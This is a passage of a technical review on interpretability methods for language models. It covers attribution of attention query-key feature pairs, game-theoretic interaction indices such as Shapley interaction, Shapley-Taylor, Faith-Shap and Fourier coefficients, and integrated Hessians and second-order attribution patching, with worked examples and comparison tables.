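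The number of terms in a score grows with the square of the number of active features. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. A 50-token prompt has 1,275 position pairs, counting each position with itself, so one head has nearly 13 million terms.

Adding up all the terms for each feature is a simple way to reduce the 10,000 pairs to 200 totals. These marginal totals show which features matter on each side, but not which pairs matter. The first-order credits for the "Mary Sue" score lost the same information. The interpretability platform Neuronpedia shows both the pair terms and the totals in its attention graphs for the model Qwen3-1.7B. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced these graphs in April in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*.

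Another approach is to look for a few shared directions instead of individual features. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the query-key space into interpretable low-rank components. An attention score is high when query and key features align within one of these components.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tried to learn the pairs directly for individual heads. Their method, QK diagonalization, pairs each query feature with a single key feature, so the number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of features. With single-direction features, they struggled to reproduce the original attention patterns accurately while keeping few features active. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the method's performance, and adding more did not help. They suspect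 that attention may not reduce to a reasonable number of such pairs.

Their earlier attempt was an attention replacement layer, a wide layer with many simple heads that learns to imitate the original attention layer. It produced some interpretable heads, but training problems stalled the work. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), He, Wang and colleagues later trained similar replacement layers, called Lorsa, for two models.

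| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Each Lorsa head writes to a single direction, which makes its output easier to interpret. One head, for example, repeats "you" when the current word was followed by "you" earlier in the text. Its score pairs a query feature for the current word, such as "thank", with key features for "previous token is 'thank'" and "current token is 'you'". But He and colleagues kept the queries and keys at their original 64 or 128 dimensions, because reducing the dimensions markedly hurt performance. Lorsa therefore divides a layer's attention into heads with narrower functions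 without making the individual scores much simpler.

Replacement layers could also help where one behaviour is spread over several heads, a possibility called attention superposition. He et al. found that about 25% of the units Lorsa learned drew on more than one original head. Jermyn et al. found that restricting each learned attention feature to one head required two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Both results are indirect evidence, and Luger et al. wrote in May 2026 that they still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model.

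Draye, Lei and colleagues instead change the model itself in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (December 2025). They add a gate to every pair of positions in every head. The gate opens with a probability that depends on the dot product of the query and key, and a closed gate blocks the connection completely. They then train the model further to minimize the expected number of open gates while keeping its prediction loss near a target.

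The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48 in the original model, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, up from 2.25. Both trained models came within 0.01 of their targets, with GPT-2 using only 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo only 0.44%. The sparse OLMo largely kept its scores on a range of benchmarks.

The circuits also became smaller. To account for 90% of a model's preference for the correct answer, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges, depending on the task. In ten attribution graphs for GPT-2, explaining 90% of a typical edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs. Computing these attributions took several minutes per graph instead of several hours.

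In the sparse GPT-2, five heads carried 80% of the connection from "large" to "small" for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", compared with more than forty in the original model. Features for bracketed tokens mainly determined the queries, and features for "opposite" and "large" mainly determined the keys. Draye and colleagues think this agrees with the antonym analysis of Haiku. But in Haiku, suppressing "opposite" features in the query was what changed the answer, so the two models may split the information differently between query and key.

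The key–query pairs in these measurements are pairs of positions, not pairs of features. Sparse post-training leaves far fewer attention scores to explain, but each remaining score still contains a product for every pair of active features. The explanation also describes the retrained model, not the original. The original may have used more than the five heads that are enough after retraining, although Draye and colleagues argue that their results suggest much of ordinary attention is redundant.

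## Interaction indices from cooperative game theory

An attention score contains only products of two features, but a threshold gate can combine any number of inputs. The contrast for one pair then depends on which other inputs are present, so measuring it once can mislead. Cooperative game theory handles this systematically. It studies games in which each coalition of players earns some value, and measures how much of the total is due to each player or group. For a neural network, the players can be words, attention heads or features. The value v(S) of a coalition S is the model's output with only the members of S present. With n players, there are 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty one.

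The scores depend on the model only through these values, so the choice of baseline affects every score. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) compares two ways of filling in absent inputs from data. If the replacement values are chosen without regard to the remaining inputs, an input the model never uses gets no credit. If the replacements must be plausible given the remaining inputs, an unused input can get credit because its value helps predict the others.

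### Möbius coefficients

The Möbius coefficient of a coalition, also called its Harsanyi dividend, is the part of its value that no smaller coalition accounts for. If s and t are the sizes of S and T, the coefficient is

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(s−t) v(T),

with the sum running over every T contained in S, including S itself and the empty coalition. For two inputs, this is the four-run contrast with all other inputs absent. For three inputs, it takes eight runs:

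a(123) = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅).

When inputs can only be present or absent, these coefficients are the synergies that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe.

The coefficients recover the value of every coalition exactly:

v(S) = Σ a(T), summed over every T contained in S.

This holds because, when each a(T) is written out, the value of any smaller coalition R appears once for every T that contains R and lies within S. Half of these appearances have a plus sign and half have a minus sign, so they cancel. Only v(S), which appears once, remains.

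The term a(T) is added only when all members of T are present, so each coefficient is the weight of an AND gate. Any function of present and absent inputs is therefore a weighted sum of ANDs. The OR of two inputs, for example, has coefficients of 1 for each input and −1 for the pair.

### Three interaction indices

Every coalition has its own Möbius coefficient, so researchers usually want a shorter summary. An interaction index can limit its values to coalitions up to a chosen order k, such as single inputs and pairs. Indices differ in how they handle larger coalitions.

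Δ(S | T) denotes the contrast of a group S measured while a set T of other inputs, called the background, is present. For a single input, the contrast is the change in output when the input is added to T. For a pair, it is the usual four-run contrast with T present in all four runs. With an empty background, Δ(S | ∅) is the Möbius coefficient a(S).

**The Shapley interaction index** averages the contrast over all backgrounds:

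I(S) = Σ [t! (n − s − t)! / (n − s + 1)!] Δ(S | T).

For a pair, this gives the same total weight to every background size from 0 to n − 2. As *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) recounts, Michel Grabisch extended the index from pairs to larger groups in 1997, and he and Marc Roubens derived it from axioms in 1999. Three of these axioms resemble those of the Shapley value:

- Linearity: the index of a sum of two games is the sum of their indices.
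- Symmetry: interchangeable players get equal scores.
- Dummy: a player that never affects the value has no interactions.

The fourth is recursive. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) explains it for three players, whose joint interaction is the interaction of two of them when the third is present minus that pair's interaction when the third is absent. For single inputs, the index equals the Shapley value.

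Shapley values already add up to the model's total change in output, so any scores for pairs come on top of that total. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, replaced the recursive axiom in order to restore completeness, which game theorists call efficiency. **The Shapley-Taylor index** gives a group smaller than k its Möbius coefficient. A group of exactly k inputs gets

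I(S) = (k/n) Σ Δ(S | T) / C(n − 1, t),

where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1. For a pair, this is the average contrast if the inputs arrive in random order and the background is whatever arrived before both members. Besides completeness, Dhamdhere and colleagues require that a pure AND of many inputs gives nothing to its subgroups below order k. The groups of order k share its whole value.

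Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, considered both of these extra axioms less natural than the original Shapley axioms. They start instead from prediction. **Faith-Shap** chooses scores for all groups up to order k so that adding the scores of the groups within a coalition predicts its value as closely as possible. The prediction must be exact for the empty and full coalitions. For the rest, it minimizes the squared error with weights proportional to

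(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)].

Tsai and colleagues prove that this is the only index of its kind that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and completeness. With k = 1, it gives the Shapley value. In terms of Möbius coefficients, the score of a group S is

a(S) + (−1)^(k−s) · [s/(k + s)] · C(k, s) · Σ [C(t − 1, k) / C(t + k − 1, k + s)] a(T),

with the sum running over the groups T that contain S and have more than k members.

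The other two indices can also be written in terms of Möbius coefficients, which makes them easier to compare. With a maximum order of two, the coefficient for a group of t ≥ 3 inputs contributes the following shares to the single inputs and pairs inside the group.

| Index | Share for each single input | Share for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/t | 1/(t − 1) |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2/[t(t − 1)] |
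| Faith-Shap | −2(t − 2)/[t(t + 1)] | 6/[t(t + 1)] |

### A three-input AND

A three-input AND equals 1 when all three inputs are present and 0 otherwise. Its only nonzero Möbius coefficient is a(123) = 1, so its scores are the shares for t = 3.

| Index, maximum order two | Each single input | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
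| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

A pair's contrast is 0 when the third input is absent and 1 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index weights these two cases equally, which gives 1/2. The Shapley-Taylor index averages over the orders in which the inputs can be added. The third input is added before both of the others in a third of those orders, which gives 1/3.

Suppose Faith-Shap gives each single input a score of p and each pair a score of q. The scores must sum to 1, so 3p + 3q = 1. The model predicts p for a coalition of one input and 2p + q, or p + 1/3, for a coalition of two. Both true values are 0 and the two sizes have equal weight, so the best fit is 1/6 too low for one input and 1/6 too high for two. This gives p = −1/6 and q = 1/2. The negative score offsets the credit that a pair receives when the third input is absent, and does not mean that any input suppresses the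 output.

Dhamdhere and colleagues raise a similar problem with the Shapley interaction index. Their example is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where one would expect each input's individual effect to be 1. The index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 3c/2 instead of c. Subtracting half of each pair's score from the Shapley values of its members restores completeness but changes the individual effects. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the new value as 1 − c/3, but their formula yields 1 − c/6, which is negative when c exceeds 6. Faith-Shap gives the same scores as this corrected version. The Shapley-Taylor index gives the expected individual effect of 1 and divides c equally among the pairs.

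The score for each pair of inputs shrinks as an AND takes more inputs. With ten inputs, each of the 45 pairs gets 1/9 from the Shapley interaction index, 1/45 from Shapley-Taylor and about 1/18 from Faith-Shap. A researcher who sees only these scores could mistake one strong ten-input conjunction for many weak pairwise ones.

### A two-of-three threshold

Suppose a feature is active when at least two of its three inputs are present, and a coalition of inputs has value 1 if it activates the feature and 0 if not. The Möbius coefficients are 0 for each single input, 1 for each pair and 1 − 3 = −2 for the triple. The triple's coefficient is negative because the three pair coefficients add up to 3, but the full coalition's value is only 1.

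The contrast for a pair depends on the third input. When that input is absent, the pair acts as an AND and the contrast is 1. When it is present, either member of the pair is enough, so the pair acts as an OR and the contrast is −1. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues found both this 0 and the triple's score of −2 surprising. But the recursive axiom explains the −2, since the pair's interaction falls from 1 to −1 when the third input is added.

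The table compares this gate with the AND and with the average of three inputs, which has no interactions. Each entry gives the score of a single input, then the score of a pair.

| Function | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/3, 1/2 | 0, 1/3 | −1/6, 1/2 |
| Two of three | 1/3, 0 | 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0 |
| Average | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 |

When limited to pairwise interactions, the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap give the threshold gate the same scores as the average, so they don't detect its threshold. Shapley-Taylor detects an interaction but gives the gate the same scores as the AND. With a maximum order of three, each index distinguishes all three functions, and Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap return the Möbius coefficients.

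The problem also occurs with more than three inputs. If a gate needs m of its n inputs, the contrast for a pair is 1 when exactly m − 2 others are present, −1 when m − 1 are present, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction index weights these two background sizes equally, so they cancel and every pair scores 0. The exceptions are OR (m = 1) and AND (m = n), where only one of the two sizes is possible. The table gives the pair scores for a gate with five inputs.

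| Inputs needed | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (OR) | −0.25 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 (AND) | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Faith-Shap does best here because its score rises with the number of inputs needed. Even so, it gives 0 to the three-of-five gate.

These zeros also depend on recording only whether the feature is active. A JumpReLU feature with three edges of 0.6 and a threshold of 1.0 is also active only when at least two of its inputs are, but its activation is 1.2 with two inputs and 1.8 with three. The Möbius coefficients of this activation are 1.2 for each pair and −1.8 for the triple, so the Shapley interaction of each pair is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3.

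Möbius coefficients identify a gate's threshold, which is the size of the smallest groups with nonzero coefficients. But they can make a simple gate look complicated. A three-of-five gate has 16 nonzero coefficients: 1 for each of its ten triples, −3 for each of its five groups of four, and 6 for the whole group. A sum and one threshold produce all of them, so the coefficient of 6 does not mean that the network has a separate mechanism for the group of five.

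### Why the indices disagree

Indices can disagree even about the sign of an interaction. Tsai and colleagues give the example of an 11-person team in which a person working alone produces nothing. A group of two or more produces one unit per member, minus 0.1 for every pair in the group because some pairs cooperate badly. With a maximum interaction order of two, the score for a pair is 0 under the Shapley interaction index, +0.1 under Shapley-Taylor and −0.09 under Faith-Shap.

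All three scores are averages of the same contrasts, with different weights.

| Others present | Contrast for a pair | Shapley interaction weight | Shapley-Taylor weight | Faith-Shap weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.9 | 10% | 18% | 5% |
| One | −1.1 | 10% | 16% | 8% |
| Two or more | −0.1 | 80% | 65% | 87% |

In this example, two people need each other when no one else is on the team, but get slightly in each other's way on a larger team. Shapley-Taylor puts the most weight on small backgrounds, meaning few other teammates, so the pair's need for each other dominates. Faith-Shap puts the most weight on medium-sized backgrounds, where people mainly obstruct each other. In the Shapley interaction index, the two effects cancel. A single score for the pair doesn't show this change of sign, so an experimenter should also report the contrast for each background size.

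The scores answer different questions:

| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | What does this group add beyond its subgroups when all other inputs are absent? |
| Shapley interaction | Does one input raise or lower the effect of the other, on average over background sizes? |
| Shapley-Taylor | How can the total output be divided among groups without crediting small groups for the effects of larger ones? |
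| Faith-Shap | Which formula of limited order best predicts the output when some inputs are missing? |

The Möbius coefficient is the most direct test for a suspected conjunction, but it relies on unusual runs in which nearly everything is absent. The Shapley interaction index also covers backgrounds in which more is present, but its averaging can hide a conjunction. Tsai and colleagues' preference for Faith-Shap makes most sense when the aim is prediction.

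Even for prediction, the best index depends on which coalitions matter. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) tested how well several indices predict a model's output when random inputs are masked. One was Faith-Banzhaf, which is related to Faith-Shap but weights all coalitions equally and need not be exact for any of them. On movie reviews of 8 to 15 words, the second-order versions of Faith-Banzhaf, Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor scored 0.96, 0.93 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

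The gap was much larger on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. With 8 to 15 sentences as inputs, second-order Faith-Banzhaf scored 0.63 and second-order Faith-Shap scored −19.14, far worse than always predicting the average. The test draws coalitions uniformly, which favours Faith-Banzhaf because that index weights them uniformly. Fourth-order Faith-Shap reached 0.73, so its low second-order score also reflects interactions among more than two sentences.

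Pairwise scores can correct misleading first-order ones. Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to a BERT model that classified movie reviews as positive or negative. In a review that began "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but their interaction was strongly positive (0.818), and the model correctly classified the review as positive.

### The Fourier basis over coalitions

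Möbius coefficients describe a function as a sum of ANDs. The Fourier basis describes it as a sum of parity functions, which depend on whether a coalition contains an even or odd number of a group's members. The parity function for a group T is +1 if the number is even and −1 if it is odd. Its coefficient is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| v(S),

with the sum running over all coalitions S, where |S∩T| is the number of members that S and T share. Adding up the parity functions, each multiplied by its coefficient, recovers every v(S) exactly.

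Kang and colleagues derive the relation between the two sets of coefficients:

a(S) = (−2)^s Σ F(T), summed over every T that contains S.

A Fourier coefficient can also be interpreted directly as an average interaction. For a pair, F is a quarter of the average contrast when all backgrounds are equally likely. Ma and colleagues prove a more general version for groups of any size, where each input is present independently with a fixed probability.

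The table gives the Fourier coefficients for the two three-input gates.

| Gate | Empty group | Each single input | Each pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | −1/8 |
| Two of three | 1/2 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

For the two-of-three gate, the formula gives a Möbius coefficient of 4 × (0 + 1/4) = 1 for each pair and −8 × 1/4 = −2 for the triple, as before. The Fourier coefficients also give another explanation for why each pair's Shapley interaction is zero. Kang and colleagues show that a pair's Shapley interaction depends only on the Fourier coefficients of groups with an even number of members, and the gate's only Fourier interaction is in the triple, which has an odd number.

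Unlike the ANDs, the parity functions are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero over all coalitions. The variance of the output is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the empty group's. For the two-of-three gate, single inputs account for 75% of the variance, pairs for none and the triple for 25%. If all coalitions have equal weight, adding pair terms to a first-order model of this gate does not improve its predictions. For the AND, single inputs and pairs each account for 43% of the variance. Ma and colleagues' additivity residual is the share of variance due to terms above a chosen order.

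Orthogonality also keeps small errors from building up. A Möbius coefficient for ten inputs adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs. If each output has an independent error of 0.01, the coefficient has a typical error of 0.32. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier basis because, they report, such noise made an earlier method for finding Möbius coefficients fail in practice. The disadvantage of the Fourier basis is that a ten-input AND has 1,024 nonzero coefficients, each about 0.001 in size, instead of one nonzero Möbius coefficient.

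### The cost of exact computation

Calculating these indices exactly for an arbitrary function takes 2ⁿ evaluations of the model. Even one pair's score requires all of them, because each of the 2ⁿ⁻² backgrounds needs four runs, and together these runs cover every coalition once. Twenty inputs require about a million evaluations. An attribution graph with 55 nodes would require 3.6 × 10¹⁶, or more than a million years at a thousand evaluations per second.

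An experimenter who has evaluated all the coalitions can compute every index from the same outputs, without running the model again. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists formulas that convert Fourier coefficients into each of the indices described here.

Some individual scores take far fewer runs to compute. The Möbius coefficient of a group of s inputs takes only 2ˢ runs, so testing a suspected triple takes eight, however many other inputs there are. If the function has no interactions above some fixed order, the number of runs needed for Faith-Shap grows only as a power of n.

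Dhamdhere and colleagues analysed longer texts by first using integrated gradients to select a few influential words, then calculating exact interactions among them. This selection can discard the inputs that matter most to an interaction, as it would in Janizek and colleagues' exclusive-or network.

Sampling coalitions avoids this selection step. For 15-word movie reviews, which have 32,768 coalitions, Tsai and colleagues needed about 890 evaluations to estimate pairwise Faith-Shap scores with an average squared error below 0.001, compared with about 2,800 for Shapley-Taylor and about 4,000 for the Shapley interaction index. Fitting a score for every pair or triple is still impractical with hundreds of inputs, and methods for that scale rely on most coefficients being close to zero.

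## Second derivatives and integrated Hessians

Derivatives can estimate interactions without running the model on many coalitions. The first derivative with respect to a feature is the change in output per unit change in that feature. The mixed second derivative with respect to two features is how much the first feature's derivative changes per unit change in the second feature. If the two features' effects add up, the mixed derivative is zero.

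Let f be the output as a function of the feature activations, and suppose an experimenter changes each activation i by δᵢ. The second-order Taylor expansion estimates the change in f as

Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ,

where the first sum runs over the features and the second over all ordered pairs i, j. Here gᵢ is the first derivative for feature i and Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative for i and j, both taken at the original activations. The matrix of all the Hᵢⱼ is the Hessian. Each pair of different features appears twice in the second sum, which cancels the ½, so the cross term for a pair is Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ.

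The cross term estimates the four-run contrast. If we expand all four runs this way and combine them, the terms that depend on only one of the two features cancel, and the cross term remains. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* for two connections into the same transformer component. For small changes, the error shrinks with the cube of their size, provided the second derivatives exist and do not change too abruptly.

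For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), both first derivatives are 1. The first-order terms therefore predict that setting both inputs to 0 changes the output by −1 − 1 = −2, but the output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The mixed second derivative is 1, so the cross term is 1 × (−1) × (−1) = +1, which accounts for the difference.

A three-input AND, x₁x₂x₃, also needs a third-order term. When all three inputs go from 1 to 0, the first-order terms sum to −3 and the three cross terms sum to +3, so the predicted change is 0, but the true change is again −1. For a ten-input AND, the prediction is −10 + 45 = +35. Adding second-order terms can therefore make a prediction much worse when the change is large and many inputs interact.

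The cross term also depends on where the experimenter takes the derivatives. For x₁x₂x₃, the mixed derivative with respect to the first two inputs is x₃. This equals 1 at the original input, matching the pair's contrast when the third input is present, and 0 at the zero baseline, matching the pair's Möbius coefficient.

### Integrated Hessians

At some inputs, the Hessian completely misses a strong interaction. In the exclusive-or network that Janizek and colleagues trained, the output is nearly flat around each of the four inputs, so the second derivatives there are zero. All the curvature lies between the inputs, so their method, integrated Hessians, averages second derivatives along the path from the baseline to the input, just as integrated gradients averages first derivatives.

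The method applies integrated gradients to its own result. The credit φᵢ(x) that integrated gradients gives to input i changes when other inputs change, so it is itself a function of all the inputs. A second application divides φᵢ among them. For two different inputs i and j and a baseline x′, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) ∫∫ st · ∂²f(x′ + st(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ds dt,

with s and t each running from 0 to 1. The entry for an input with itself, Γᵢᵢ, has the same form plus a first-order term, (xᵢ − xᵢ′) times the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ over the same points. Each row of the matrix adds up to that input's integrated gradients credit, and the whole matrix adds up to the change in output.

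For x₁x₂ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients attributes x₁x₂/2 to each input. Applying the method again splits each attribution equally between the two inputs, so all four entries are ¼ at (1, 1). The table compares this with other functions of two inputs at the same point.

| Function | Each single-input entry | Each pair entry | Möbius coefficient of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ¼ | ¼ | 1 |
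| OR | ¾ | −¼ | −1 |
| Average | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | ½ | −½ | −2 |

Integrated gradients gives the first three functions the same credits, but integrated Hessians separates them. It also distinguishes exclusive-or at (1, 1) from the empty input, where every entry is zero.

Integrated Hessians still assigns half of the AND's output to the single inputs, although neither input has any effect alone. It therefore fails what Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the baseline test for interactions, which requires a method to assign all of a pair's synergy to the pair. They also describe an augmented version of Integrated Hessians that passes the test.

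In the table, each pair entry is a quarter of the Möbius coefficient, but this ratio depends on the function. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, which has the same truth table as the AND, the two pair entries together receive 2% of the output and x₁ alone receives 98%. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the Shapley-Taylor index of order two as approximating integrated Hessians by sampling coalitions. That can't be right in general, because Shapley-Taylor gives the whole of x₁x₂ to the pair.

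Janizek and colleagues tested integrated Hessians on networks they had trained to compute known interactions. In one test, the target was a weighted sum of the ten pairwise products of five random inputs. For individual examples, the rank correlation between each pair's true contribution and its score was 0.991 for integrated Hessians, 0.992 for the exact Shapley interaction index and 0.008 for the Hessian at the input.

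The last figure probably makes the ordinary Hessian look worse than it is. For a weighted sum of products, the Hessian consists of the weights, which are the same for every example. Multiplying each weight by its two inputs, as the Taylor cross term does, would recover the contributions exactly.

In a second test, the target was a sum of pairwise minimums and maximums, which are ANDs and ORs when the inputs are 0 or 1. The correlation fell to 0.313 for integrated Hessians and 0.271 for the Shapley interaction index. Since even an exact index did poorly, the target may partly explain the low correlations. A term such as max(x₁, x₂) also contains effects of single inputs, which a pair score is supposed to leave out.

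The researchers also timed the methods on 1,000 examples. Integrated Hessians was slower than the alternatives with 5 inputs, but its relative speed improved as the number of inputs grew. With 500 inputs, estimating the Shapley interaction index from samples would have taken about 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians needed fewer than 300 points along the path on every problem they tried, and often only about 50.

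In DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify movie reviews, "painfully" had negative credit but a large positive interaction with "funny". Negative adjectives describing the same noun also interacted positively with each other. The model was already 99.8% confident that "a bad movie" was negative, so adding "terrible", "awful" and "horrible" changed little. This is the OR-like pattern, and its sign is positive here because the output measures positive sentiment.

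### The ReLU problem

The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes AND for inputs of 0 and 1, so its interaction is 1. But its graph consists of two flat surfaces that meet along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, so its second derivative is zero off that line and undefined on it. Standard software returns zero everywhere.

An uncorrected computation of integrated Hessians for this function gives 0 for each pair entry and about 0.15 for each single-input entry, which add up to 0.31 instead of 1. Including the bend gives 0.17 for each pair entry and 0.33 for each single-input entry, which add up to 1. A failure of completeness can therefore be a sign that the calculation has missed some curvature.

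Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus,

SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)),

after training and without retraining the network. The parameter β controls the sharpness of the bend. Its width is roughly proportional to 1/β, and the second derivative at its centre is β/4. For the AND above, the choice of β has the following effects.

| β | Highest second derivative | Four-run interaction | Taylor cross term at (1, 1) |
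|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.86 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.99 | effectively 0 |

A small β makes the function easy to integrate but changes what it computes, so the interaction comes out much too small. Increasing β brings the function closer to the ReLU but confines the curvature to a narrow band, which widely spaced integration points can miss. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of points needed has an upper bound that grows with β². They saw the same tendency in randomly initialized networks with 5 and 10 layers.

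The last column shows that the plain Taylor expansion still fails after smoothing. At (1, 1), the pre-activation is 1, which is far from the bend when β is large, so the local curvature is almost zero even though both inputs are necessary. Second derivatives at the original input therefore miss a conjunction whose pre-activation is well past the bend. Integrated Hessians can detect it because the integration path crosses the bend.

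### Jumps and smooth activations

A JumpReLU is harder to smooth. Suppose its threshold is 1 and we replace the jump with a ramp 0.01 wide. The slope rises from 0 to 100 at the start of the ramp and falls to 1 at its end. The second derivative therefore has a positive spike with an area of 100, followed by a negative spike with an area of 99. An integration that samples one spike better than the other can produce a large error of either sign. The bound for SoftPlus networks doesn't cover this case.

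Most language models avoid both problems in their own layers. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied GPT-2 and Pythia models, which use a smooth function called GELU; Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which use SwiGLU; and Gemma 2, which uses GeGLU. SwiGLU and GeGLU multiply two projections of the incoming vector after passing one through a smooth function, so they can produce cross terms directly, as x₁x₂ does. Softmax is also smooth, and so is normalization unless its denominator approaches zero.

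But a smooth function can still be nearly linear at the original input and bend sharply further away. GELU resembles ReLU for large positive and negative inputs, so a neuron whose input is well above the bend may again have almost no curvature. In an attribution graph, transcoders with ReLU or JumpReLU features replace the MLPs, and the second derivatives through those features are zero. Taking second derivatives through the original model avoids these zeros but doesn't identify which transcoder feature computes the conjunction.

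### Hessian-vector products

For n features, the Hessian has n² entries, but a researcher can compute one column without the rest. The method first computes the gradient with one backward pass. It then takes the dot product of the gradient with a chosen vector v and differentiates the result with a second backward pass:

Hv = ∇(∇f · v).

If v contains δⱼ for feature j and zeros elsewhere, entry i of the Hessian-vector product Hv is Hᵢⱼδⱼ. Multiplying that entry by δᵢ gives the cross term for i and j, so one Hessian-vector product gives the cross terms of feature j with every other feature.

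In the study-room function, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, the derivative with respect to the book is 3 + 2·desk·lamp. Differentiating again with respect to either the desk or the lamp gives 2 when all three objects are present. Both values are correct contrasts for a room that contains the third object. But they don't show that the interaction requires all three objects, because two separate pairwise terms, 2·book·desk + 2·book·lamp, would give the same values.

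*Hessian Surgery* (2026), which applies such products to a network's parameters, reports that they use memory of the same order as a single gradient. Zhang and Wang, who apply them to activations, measured a running time 2.8 to 2.9 times that of ordinary first-order attribution. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) reports that for models with 10 to 100 billion parameters, a single product over the parameters needs more memory than one GPU has, and that existing software for dividing a model among several GPUs prevents the second backward pass. Granziol's package makes that pass possible when the GPUs are in one machine.

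### Second-order attribution patching

Attribution patching is a fast estimate of activation patching. It multiplies the change in each component's activation by the gradient of the output, which avoids running the model once for every component. This product is the first-order Taylor term, so it is exact only where the output responds linearly.

Zhang and Wang add the second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in one component's activation vector and H is the Hessian with respect to that vector. They compute this term with a Hessian-vector product. For large changes, they divide δ into several steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each one. The upper bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K², where K is the number of steps.

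They compared these estimates with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task, using models of up to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual task, the model completes a statement of fact.

| Model and task | First-order | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
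|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

A single step reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. The exception was Pythia-410M on IOI, where the change in activation was too large for the expansion to be accurate and the correction overshot, much as it does for the ten-input AND. Using five steps fixed this. On the factual tasks, most of the error remained after the correction in every model.

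This can matter a lot for finding a circuit. For example, one head in GPT-2 small detects repeated names, and its true effect on IOI was 0.77, the seventh largest of 144 heads. First-order attribution estimated the effect at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th, while the one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. The five-step version beat two first-order methods on both of the benchmark's faithfulness scores in five of six tests of whole circuits.

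Most of the curvature came from the rest of the network. When Zhang and Wang corrected a neuron's estimate using only the curvature of its own activation function, the error exceeded 750%, which was larger than with no correction. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. An experimenter therefore can't find strong interactions by checking only which neurons are near a bend in their activation functions.

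These gains concern the effect of one component at a time. The term ½δᵀHδ describes how the entries of a single head's output interact, and leaves out the cross terms between heads. Zhang and Wang say that measuring those would require a number of products proportional to the square of the number of components. They did not run the experiment, but one product per component should be enough if the changes are fixed in advance, because each product already contains that component's cross terms with all the others.

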